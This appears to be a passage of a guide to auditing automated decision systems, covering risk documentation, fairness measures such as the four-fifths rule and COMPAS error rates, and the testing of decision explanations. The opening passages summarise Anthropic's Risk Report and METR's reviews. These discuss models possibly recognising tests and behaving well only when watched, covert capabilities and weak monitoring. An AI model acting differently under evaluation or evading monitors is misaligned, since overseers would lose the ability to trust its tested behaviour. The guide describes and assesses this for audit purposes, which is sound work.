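The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Other claims are that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. A section on limitations gives counter-evidence, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

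This structure lets a reader see what the argument depends on most. The "very unlikely" in the third claim rests on four supporting arguments, each of which reaches only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, if a model behaved well because it recognised tests, that could undermine more than one of them.

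Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

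The reasons for the agreement matter more here than the agreement itself. A conclusion that depends on what models cannot yet do will weaken as models become more capable, even if Anthropic changes nothing else. An auditor of the benefits agency could face a similar situation if wrongful investigations were rare only because the agency had too few investigators. She should report that reason along with the number of wrongful investigations, since the number would rise as soon as the agency hired more investigators.

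METR's review was "relatively lightweight", and its only source was the internal version of the report, so the reviewers could judge whether the argument supported the conclusion but could not independently check the underlying facts. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions before publication.

In May, METR (2026) objected to the reasoning in the previous edition of Anthropic's Risk Report, finding that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. More access allowed a different kind of disagreement in November, when METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed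 Anthropic's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had concluded they had not. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the threshold is a pace of progress twice what it was before AI sped it up.

### When documentation becomes a paper exercise

Critics of documentation requirements argue that organisations learn to produce the documents without changing their systems. A risk register costs less than a redesign, and an auditor who counts documents rewards whoever writes the most. Kim and colleagues worry that their own prototype could be used in this way.

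The evidence on published records partly supports the critics. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Most of the popular models had one, but developers filled in the section on training most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Auditors need most of the information they left out. Many of these developers are volunteers, so commercial vendors may do better or worse. But Verma and colleagues report that AI developers in general often regard documentation as optional, because it takes time and they work on several projects at once.

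A long report can still be incomplete. Anthropic's runs to 186 pages, but examples missing from the public version changed METR's view of the monitoring. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims provide some of this structure, but a phrase such as "somewhat unlikely" has no agreed threshold, so it's hard to say what result would prove the claim wrong.

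Publishing a list of the missing evidence would help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check the missing items, but they can see which conclusions depend on them. Revisions should also be documented. In March, METR (2026) published its reviews of two successive versions of another Anthropic risk report and explained how the reviews differed.

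Even a bad record is useful, because it commits the organisation to a version of events that an auditor can test. She can pick ten successful appeals and look for them in the incident records, then choose several mitigations marked "complete" and look for the corresponding entries in the change history. She can also check whether anyone edited the risk register between the launch and the week before the audit. The most revealing thing to ask staff is which decisions the register has changed. If nobody can name a threshold they moved, a feature they dropped or a launch they delayed because of it, the organisation probably wrote the register for the auditor.

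## Measuring errors and unequal outcomes

A vendor's or deployer's records usually include its own figures for errors and differences between groups. An auditor should recalculate these figures from individual decisions, which takes little more than counting and division. Choosing a measure, deciding which decisions to count together, and telling a real difference from chance are harder.

### What the common measures count

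In the previous section's example, the benefits agency flagged 500 of 10,000 claims for fraud, and 350 of those flags were wrong. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 claims were in fact fraudulent (this figure is also invented).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 350 | 9,450 | 9,800 |

Three measures of error follow from these counts:

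| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Honest claims flagged / all honest claims | 350 / 9,800 = 3.6% |
| False negative rate | Fraudulent claims missed / all fraudulent claims | 50 / 200 = 25% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Correct flags / all flags | 150 / 500 = 30% |

The agency could truthfully say that it leaves 96% of honest claimants unflagged, and a critic could reply that 70% of its flags are wrong. An auditor should publish the counts so that readers can work out both figures.

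Calibration is a property of scores rather than of yes-or-no decisions. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whichever group they belong to:

P(outcome | score = *s*, group A) = P(outcome | score = *s*, group B), for every score *s*

How useful calibration is depends on the outcome being predicted. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was close to calibrated for cost, but it understated how sick Black patients were.

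The other two measures, selection rate and impact ratio, describe how favourable outcomes are distributed. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who get the favourable outcome, divided by the number considered. Its impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Neither calculation requires knowing who deserved to be selected, so auditors can calculate the ratio for live systems, as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) point out in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Employers seldom learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job, so they usually cannot calculate a false negative rate. To calculate one, even the benefits agency would have to investigate a random sample of the claims it had not flagged. Only one in 190 of these is fraudulent, so a sample of 500 would turn up two or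 three fraudulent claims.

The drawback of this convenience is that a useless tool can have a good impact ratio. A tool that picked applicants by lottery, for example, would have a ratio close to 1.0 for every large group.

### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from the guidelines of the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's rate, federal agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group whatever the employer intended. The employer can still defend the procedure by showing that it is a valid way to select people for the job. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnicity but not age or disability, so an auditor who applies the threshold to older applicants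 should tell her readers that the guidelines don't cover age.

The ratio takes no account of how many people it rests on. For that, auditors commonly use the two-proportion *z*-test:

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator estimates how much the gap would vary by chance if the groups had the same underlying rate. In that case, *z* would fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

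Suppose an employer selects 600 of 1,000 men and 180 of 400 women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The combined rate is 780 / 1,400, or 55.7%, which makes the denominator of *z* 0.0294 and *z* about 5.1. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

Now suppose a smaller employer selects 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women. The rates and the ratio are the same, but *z* is only about 0.95. If the employer selected one more of the 20 women, the ratio would rise to 0.83, above the threshold.

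*An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, an early statistical critique, showed that the rule can produce large errors of both kinds, flagging groups with equal chances of selection and missing real differences. If two groups of 20 applicants each have exactly a 50% chance of selection, the ratio of their selection rates will fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time. But an employer that selected 6,000 of 10,000 men and 5,000 of 10,000 women would pass with a ratio of 0.83, although *z* would be about 14. The guidelines allow for both problems. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant.

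However, a small *z* does not show that a tool treats groups equally. With 20 applicants in each group and a selection rate near 50%, a gap would have to be about 31 percentage points to reach significance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes that auditors state the smallest disparity they could have detected in each group. This would stop a deployer from presenting "no significant difference" in groups of 20 as evidence of equal treatment.

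Audits can also leave out small groups. New York City's hiring law lets the auditor exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish this exemption because it can exclude Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, among others. A fixed percentage is a poor test of whether a group is large enough to analyse, since a group that makes up 1% of 200,000 applicants has 2,000 members.

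The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a tool advances 98% of one group and 92% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94. But the tool rejects 2% of the first group and 8% of the second, so members of the second group are four times as likely to be rejected. When nearly everyone passes, an auditor should report the rejection rates too.

In the United States, the legal standing of the rule is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The opinion does not amend the law or end claims by private parties or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has since sent the White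 House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review. An auditor can still use 0.8 as a benchmark, but she should name the law, contract or policy that makes it the criterion.

### Two failures that add up to a pass

Suppose that one tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63, against group B |
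| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.57, against group A |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, and the absolute value of *z* is above 4 for both, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The two groups have equal selection rates when the jobs are combined, but a member of group B who applies for job 1 is still less likely to be selected than a member of group A.

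Combining data from two jobs can also create a disparity that exists in neither. If one job accepts 80% of applicants from each group and the other accepts 20%, the group with a larger share of its applicants in the second job will have a lower overall rate. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job first. This is consistent with the EEOC's guidelines, which refer to the selection process "for a job".

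### Four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that totals hid disparities of this kind in the recommendations of pymetrics, the company whose hiring games Wilson and colleagues had audited earlier. The data covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

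Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. The model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5, on average 58.2% of applicants, were recommended. Employers had an average of 2,404 applications per position, so they were unlikely to look at the applicants who were not recommended.

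The data agreement, which the paper reproduces, gave pymetrics no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could require the researchers to remove confidential information, but nothing else. It could also delay publication by up to another 30 days to file patents. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have the paper record its efforts. These terms are better than most auditors get, but either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the researchers would then have had to stop using the data. They also had to delete the data when the agreement expired, which makes it hard for anyone else to repeat the analysis.

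Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. All the aggregate impact ratios were above 0.8, consistent with the company's earlier research. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the absolute value of *z* was at least 1.96.

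When an auditor runs hundreds of tests, some will flag a difference by chance. With a 5% false alarm rate, the significance test alone would flag about 39 of 772 positions even if every position treated the groups equally. The researchers therefore added the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It ranks the *m* tests from the smallest *p*-value (the probability of a gap at least that large by chance) to the largest. It then finds the last test in the ranking, number *k*, whose *p*-value is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and counts only the tests up to that one as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%.

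| Group | Aggregate impact ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | After correction | Share of the group's applications that went to positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.84 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 0.87 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 0.92 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 0.96 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

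Which column matters depends on who is using the results. An auditor who scans a vendor's whole business needs the corrected figure, because otherwise she will accuse some clients whose results are due to chance. A regulator that investigates one employer for independent reasons is running a single test, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that the uncorrected result may be equally relevant in that case.

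The affected positions were popular, so although they made up 10.6% of positions, they received over a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended. The same calculation for Asian applicants gives 29,320. Analysing race and sex together showed that nearly 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, although women as a whole faced adverse impact at fewer than 2% of positions.

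This does not contradict Wilson and colleagues' audit of seven of the models, because a model can stay within a limit on adverse impact in its training data and exceed it among the people who later apply. The new study cannot establish whether this happened. It also provides no evidence on whether the games predict success in a job or on what employers did with the recommendations. Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation, but an employer may have a lawful justification for it.

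New York City's published guidance appears to let a vendor's auditor combine data from many employers before calculating the ratios. If an auditor had done this with the pymetrics data, the tool would have cleared the 0.8 threshold for every racial group.

### Rejected everywhere

Group comparisons miss another kind of harm, in which the same person is rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues compared how often applicants received no recommendations with how often this would happen if the decisions for each position were independent. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. As a rough comparison, if the four decisions were independent and each had the data's average rejection rate of 41.8%, about 3% of applicants would be rejected for all four positions.

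Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or around 20 people, got no recommendation. This figure has attracted attention, but the finding for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on more than 35,000 people. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications the researchers examined.

Part of the reason is that the company reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application made in that period. Employers also shared 42 of the models, and an applicant who failed at one employer would automatically fail at another with the same model. By contrast, the researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US firms, which probably did not all rely on one vendor.

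They also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. None of the 939 people with usable results failed them all, and even the least successful would have been recommended by 52. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions before the chance of being rejected from all of them fell below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

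Repeated rejection could be fair if the games measured something that every employer needs, but the study could not test this because it had no independent measure of applicants' ability. An auditor who examines one employer at a time will never see the repeated rejections. A vendor's auditor can easily look for them if the data identify the same applicant across employers.

### The COMPAS dispute

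COMPAS, the score that US courts used to predict reoffending, is still the standard example of two sides measuring fairness differently. In 2016 ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* described how reporters obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, under the state's open-records law. They matched people to criminal records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The scores ran from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated anything above 4 as higher risk. Their results for the two largest groups were:

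| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as White defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among people who did reoffend, White defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black defendants.

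Northpointe, which made COMPAS, analysed the same data and rejected this conclusion in Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that precision was similar for both groups, meaning that roughly six in ten defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended, whatever their race. Another group of researchers found that the scores were also well calibrated.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that a mistake in how the reporters built their two-year dataset inflated the overall reoffending rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%. The mistake affects precision but makes little difference to the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica's argument relied. The racial gap in those rates persisted at the higher threshold critics proposed, so the choice of threshold did not create it.

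### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that no score could deliver together under these conditions. The reason is a formula that links four quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates:

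FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

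If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Take 1,000 people from each group, with the base rates in ProPublica's data, and imagine a score that has 60% precision and catches 60% of reoffenders in both groups:

| | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 510 | 390 |
| Correctly flagged | 306 | 234 |
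| Wrongly flagged | 204 | 156 |
| People who do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 42% | 26% |

No one in this example is treated differently because of race. The groups could have both equal precision and equal false positive rates only if their base rates were equal or the score never wrongly flagged anyone. A designer could equalise the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for one group, but precision would then differ, and two defendants with the same score could receive different labels.

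The result weakens ProPublica's argument that unequal error rates show the score is biased. In ProPublica's counts, the difference in base rates accounts for about 15 to 17 of the 21 percentage points between the two false positive rates, depending on which group's precision and false negative rate are held fixed. Northpointe's defence is also incomplete, because equal precision does not help the people harmed by the errors. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk label adds a fixed penalty. If the penalty were six extra months in jail, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve an average of about 1.3 months more than White defendants.

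The base rates may also be misleading because they are based on arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a White person for the same conduct, the recorded gap in reoffending is too large and some of the "correct" predictions reflect policing. No fairness formula can reveal this, because every measure in the table uses the same arrest records.

An auditor therefore has to choose a measure that suits the decision, as Selbst and colleagues argue. The false positive rate should probably come first where a flag leads to detention or a stopped payment. Precision matters more where staff need to know how far to trust a flag. Where a high score brings extra help, as in some programmes to reduce reoffending, people wrongly given a low score have the stronger complaint.

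### When nobody recorded race or age

All these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants, partly because employers could decide whether pymetrics collected it. Bommasani and colleagues did not estimate the missing values. They expect their figures to understate the total harm, because they could not count applicants who left the race question blank or test positions where fewer than 30 people had answered it. This is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if those who answered differ from those who did not.

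An auditor can partly check this by comparing the selection rates of people who answered the question and people who left it blank. If the rates are far apart, the people who answered do not represent the rest well. She can also ask a random sample of applicants for the information separately and promise that recruiters will not see it.

Otherwise she may have to estimate group membership from a proxy. In US lending, analysts often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. It gives a probability for each group, such as a 70% chance that an applicant is Hispanic. These estimates can be useful for large groups but are too unreliable for decisions about an individual. First names and graduation years give similarly rough estimates of sex and age.

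Mistakes in a proxy usually make disparities look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 60% of 1,000 applicants in group A and 40% of 1,000 in group B, a ratio of 0.67. If the proxy assigns a random quarter of each group to the other, the measured rates are 55% and 45%. The ratio rises to 0.82, and a lender that should fail the four-fifths rule passes. A proxy can also exaggerate a disparity. If the Black applicants it mistakes for White live in richer areas and are approved more often, those it correctly identifies as Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole. An auditor should therefore test the proxy on people whose group she knows, and report how the ratio changes across the plausible range of errors.

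Missing data can be a finding. Under the EEOC's guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the required records if a group is underrepresented in its workforce.

Such data may become scarcer in the United States. In December 2026 the EEOC voted to end a 1966 requirement that large employers report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate, and that the agency can still subpoena data for an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the only vote against, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination". The reports covered employees rather than applicants, so nobody could have calculated an impact ratio from them, but they helped investigators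 decide where to look. Some employers may now see less reason to collect the information.

### Paired tests of language models

Paired testing avoids missing data because the auditor assigns the characteristic. It works especially well on language models, since an auditor can send the same résumé to a model hundreds of times without taking up recruiters' time.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used 801 real applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district. Each included a résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers. They first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate every applicant from 1, "definitely do not hire", to 5, "definitely hire", and calculated impact ratios. The results depended on the threshold, as Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to receive a 5 but less likely to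 receive at least a 4. Many of the differences were also imprecise because the samples were small. Even a precise ratio could not have shown whether the model favoured a group or the group's applicants were better qualified.

The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. They changed the name, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex, but kept the qualifications the same. To check that the changes worked, they asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time. Because all eight versions came from the same application, a consistent difference in ratings had to come from the changed details.

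The study tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones, though the racial differences were smaller for Mistral's models. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when researchers reworded the instructions, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules, removed the interviews, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

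These models are now several generations old, and Gaebler and colleagues cite other studies from the same period that found differences in the opposite direction. An auditor therefore cannot assume the direction of a bias or use these results to predict which groups a current hiring tool favours. She has to test the exact model, instructions and job the employer uses, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

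A paired test can also miss disparities. If a tool deletes names and pronouns before the model receives the file, a test that changes only those details will find no effect, even if the model gives lower ratings for a college or an employment gap that is more common in one group. The impact ratio would pick up that disparity, so an auditor of a hiring tool should use both methods where possible. Age is particularly hard to test in pairs because changing a graduation year from 2015 to 1985 either adds thirty years of work experience or leaves thirty years unexplained, and either might explain a lower rating.

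## Testing the explanations given for decisions

Comparing groups can show that a lender refuses older applicants more often, but it can't show why the lender refused a particular applicant. Many deployers therefore give reasons for individual decisions. An auditor should test these reasons like any other claim, because an explanation can be clear and plausible but still false.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

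An applicant refused a loan wants to know whether the lender made a mistake, whether he has grounds to contest the decision, and what he could change before applying again. The lender needs to know when to overrule the model and where its faults are. An auditor needs to know whether the reasons people are given are the real reasons for their results, and whether similar people are given similar reasons.

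One explanation rarely serves all three. A table of forty inputs and their effects could help an engineer find a coding error, but most applicants could not use it.

The company that explains a decision and the person who receives the explanation can have conflicting interests. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. In a cooperative setting, such as a company selling skin cancer detection software to doctors, both sides gain from an accurate explanation because the company wants doctors to understand the software. The setting is adversarial when a bank refuses a loan, because the bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal and so has a reason to give one that the applicant can't contest.

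### One refusal, explained in four ways

Suppose a lender uses this invented formula and approves anyone who scores at least 1.0:

score = 0.05 × income in thousands − 0.8 × missed payments

An applicant with an income of 32 and one missed payment scores 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8, and the lender refuses him. It could explain the refusal in several ways.

**Reason codes** are standard phrases from a fixed list. US mortgage lenders choose from nine codes to report why they refused an application, including debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral and "other". Codes are short and easy to compare across thousands of decisions, but they don't show how far the applicant was from approval.

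**A counterfactual explanation** describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. With an income of 36, the applicant would have scored 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, and the lender would have approved him. It would also have approved him at his present income if he had not missed the payment. Both statements are true, but only the first could help him get approved in future, since he can't undo a missed payment.

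**Feature attribution** compares the applicant with a baseline and divides the difference in score among the inputs. If the baseline is someone with an income of 40 and no missed payments, who scores 2.0, the applicant scores 1.2 lower. Income contributes 0.05 × (32 − 40) = −0.4 to the difference, and the missed payment contributes −0.8.

A model simple enough to read needs no separate explanation. Anyone with this formula can work out all of the above and check the lender's arithmetic.

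The counterfactual points to income, while the attribution gives the missed payment twice as much weight as income. Both are correct because they describe different things. The counterfactual shows how the applicant could gain the 0.2 points he needs for approval. The attribution accounts for the 1.2-point difference between him and the baseline applicant, which doesn't depend on the approval threshold. If the lender raised the threshold to 1.5, the attribution would stay the same, but the applicant would need an income of 46.

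The attribution depends on the baseline. Compared with someone who only just qualifies, with an income of 36 and one missed payment, the applicant loses 0.2 points for income and nothing for the missed payment. The lender could therefore defend either naming the missed payment as the main reason or leaving it out. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes the same effect in neural networks, where an input that matters against one baseline can be irrelevant against another. An auditor who receives an attribution without its baseline should first ask for the baseline.

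### The Shapley formula

Attribution is easy when a model only adds up its inputs. When inputs interact, the effect of each one depends on the others, and someone has to decide how to share the credit. The best-known rule comes from game theory and underlies SHAP, a widely used family of explanation methods. The Shapley value of input *i* is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

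Here *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. In the simplest version, *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The method starts with every input at its baseline value and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. It measures how much the score changes when input *i* switches, and averages that change over every possible order.

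Suppose the lender also subtracts 0.4 from anyone who has both an income below 35 and a missed payment:

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 |
| Income | 1.6 |
| Missed payment | 1.2 |
| Both | 0.4 |

Income lowers the score by 0.4 if it switches first and by 0.8 if it switches second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.6. The missed payment lowers the score by 0.8 if it switches first and by 1.2 if it switches second, so its value is −1.0. Together they account for the full gap of 1.6. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so for many models the software has to estimate the values.

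A method also needs a rule for inputs that are "absent" from a set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares two common rules. One fills in absent inputs from a baseline or reference population. The other takes the model's average prediction for people who share the applicant's known values. The two rules agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which they seldom are in data about people. If postcode predicts income, for example, the second rule can give postcode some credit even when the model never uses it. The first rule avoids this, but may require the model to score people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

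### How often the methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and eight predictive models, and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% said they met such disagreements in their everyday work, and they had no principled way of resolving them. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both methods put the inputs in the same order.

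Bordt and colleagues illustrate this with one person and one model that predicts income from 12 inputs. Using the same model and data, a version of SHAP assigned a large share of the importance to the first input, while a method called DiCE assigned the most to the ninth.

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which attribution is correct, because each method defines importance differently. They want anyone who publishes attributions to state the assumptions behind them. This would help a researcher, but it wouldn't solve the problem for someone refused a loan. Bordt and colleagues argue that a lender that can choose the method, its settings and the comparison group can also influence which reasons the applicant sees. Counterfactuals also leave the lender a choice, but each one is either true or false, so an auditor can check a lender's claim that an income of 36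 would have been enough.

### Why one person cannot detect a false explanation

The lender may also mislead people deliberately. Ulrich Aïvodji, Dylan Slack and their respective colleagues have shown that the owner of a discriminatory model can produce explanations that make the model look fair to outsiders. A plausible explanation is therefore very weak evidence that a decision was lawful.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare an applicant to someone turned away from a nightclub. The bouncer rejects him because of his skin colour but blames his white shoes. He is wearing white shoes, so everything he can observe fits the explanation. They prove that nobody can tell from one decision and one explanation whether a provider is honest or has made up a legitimate reason to fit the case.

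If a bouncer turns someone away and falsely blames their white shoes, the lie can be detected when someone else in white shoes gets in. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that if a model uses a forbidden characteristic, at least one pair of possible applicants must be identical in every legitimate respect but receive different decisions.

Finding such a pair can take many attempts. The researchers trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers, then swapped sensitive details between customers and checked whether the decisions changed. Swapping employment, sex and marital status, age and foreign status together changed 4.25% of decisions on average. Swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. The researchers estimated that a tester would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident of detecting the discrimination. At these average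 rates, the formula for random checks in the section on access gives lower figures, roughly 110 and 1,700. The rates varied widely between the 30 networks, which may explain the difference.

Few applicants could test 160 pairs, and a company can block anyone who sends too many queries. An auditor with permission to query the model could easily test even 2,555. But in the proof, the explanation covers every legitimate factor, while real notices usually give only the main reasons. If two applicants with the same stated reasons get different decisions, the cause could be a lawful factor missing from the notice, so the auditor should look for one before accusing the lender of lying.

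### Four tests for an auditor

An auditor can test an explanation by changing the factor it names and rerunning the decision. In the loan example, she would submit the same application with an income of 36 and expect an approval. She should also try 35, which should still fail. If it is approved, the lender has overstated the income the applicant needs. She can then change something the notice did not mention, such as the postcode. If the decision changes, the notice left out a factor that mattered. Whenever she changes the income, she must also update any figure calculated from it, such as a debt-to-income ratio.

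Rerunning a model with changed inputs can show that an explanation identifies the right factors but understates their effect. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, trained a model on US census data as a stand-in for a hiring tool. One rejected woman scored 28.1, and the explanation attributed a combined loss of 21.5 points to her sex, age and race. When Barach set those three inputs to the values of the advantaged groups and reran the model, her score rose by about 38 points and she passed. The explanation came from a simpler linear model fitted to the scores, which can miss part of what a more complicated model does.

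The same study shows why large attributions are a poor guide to which decisions were affected. Barach ranked decisions by the share of the attribution that went to protected characteristics, and used the ranking to try to identify those that changed on a rerun. The ranking had an AUROC of 0.265, worse than guessing. Someone far below the threshold can have a large attribution for sex and still fail when sex is removed, while a small attribution can change the outcome for someone close to the threshold.

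The auditor can compare the reasons given to applicants with nearly the same finances. If one applicant's rejection notice cites an income of 33, but another applicant with the same income and record was approved, the stated reason doesn't explain why the outcomes differed. The auditor should also compare the reasons given to different groups, even where their approval rates are equal.

An auditor can test an explanation by repeating it with a second method that makes different assumptions. If the main factor is the same under both methods, she can have more confidence in it. If it differs, she should first give both methods the same baseline and the same treatment of absent inputs. If the results still differ, she should report both and rerun the decision with changed inputs to establish what would have changed it.

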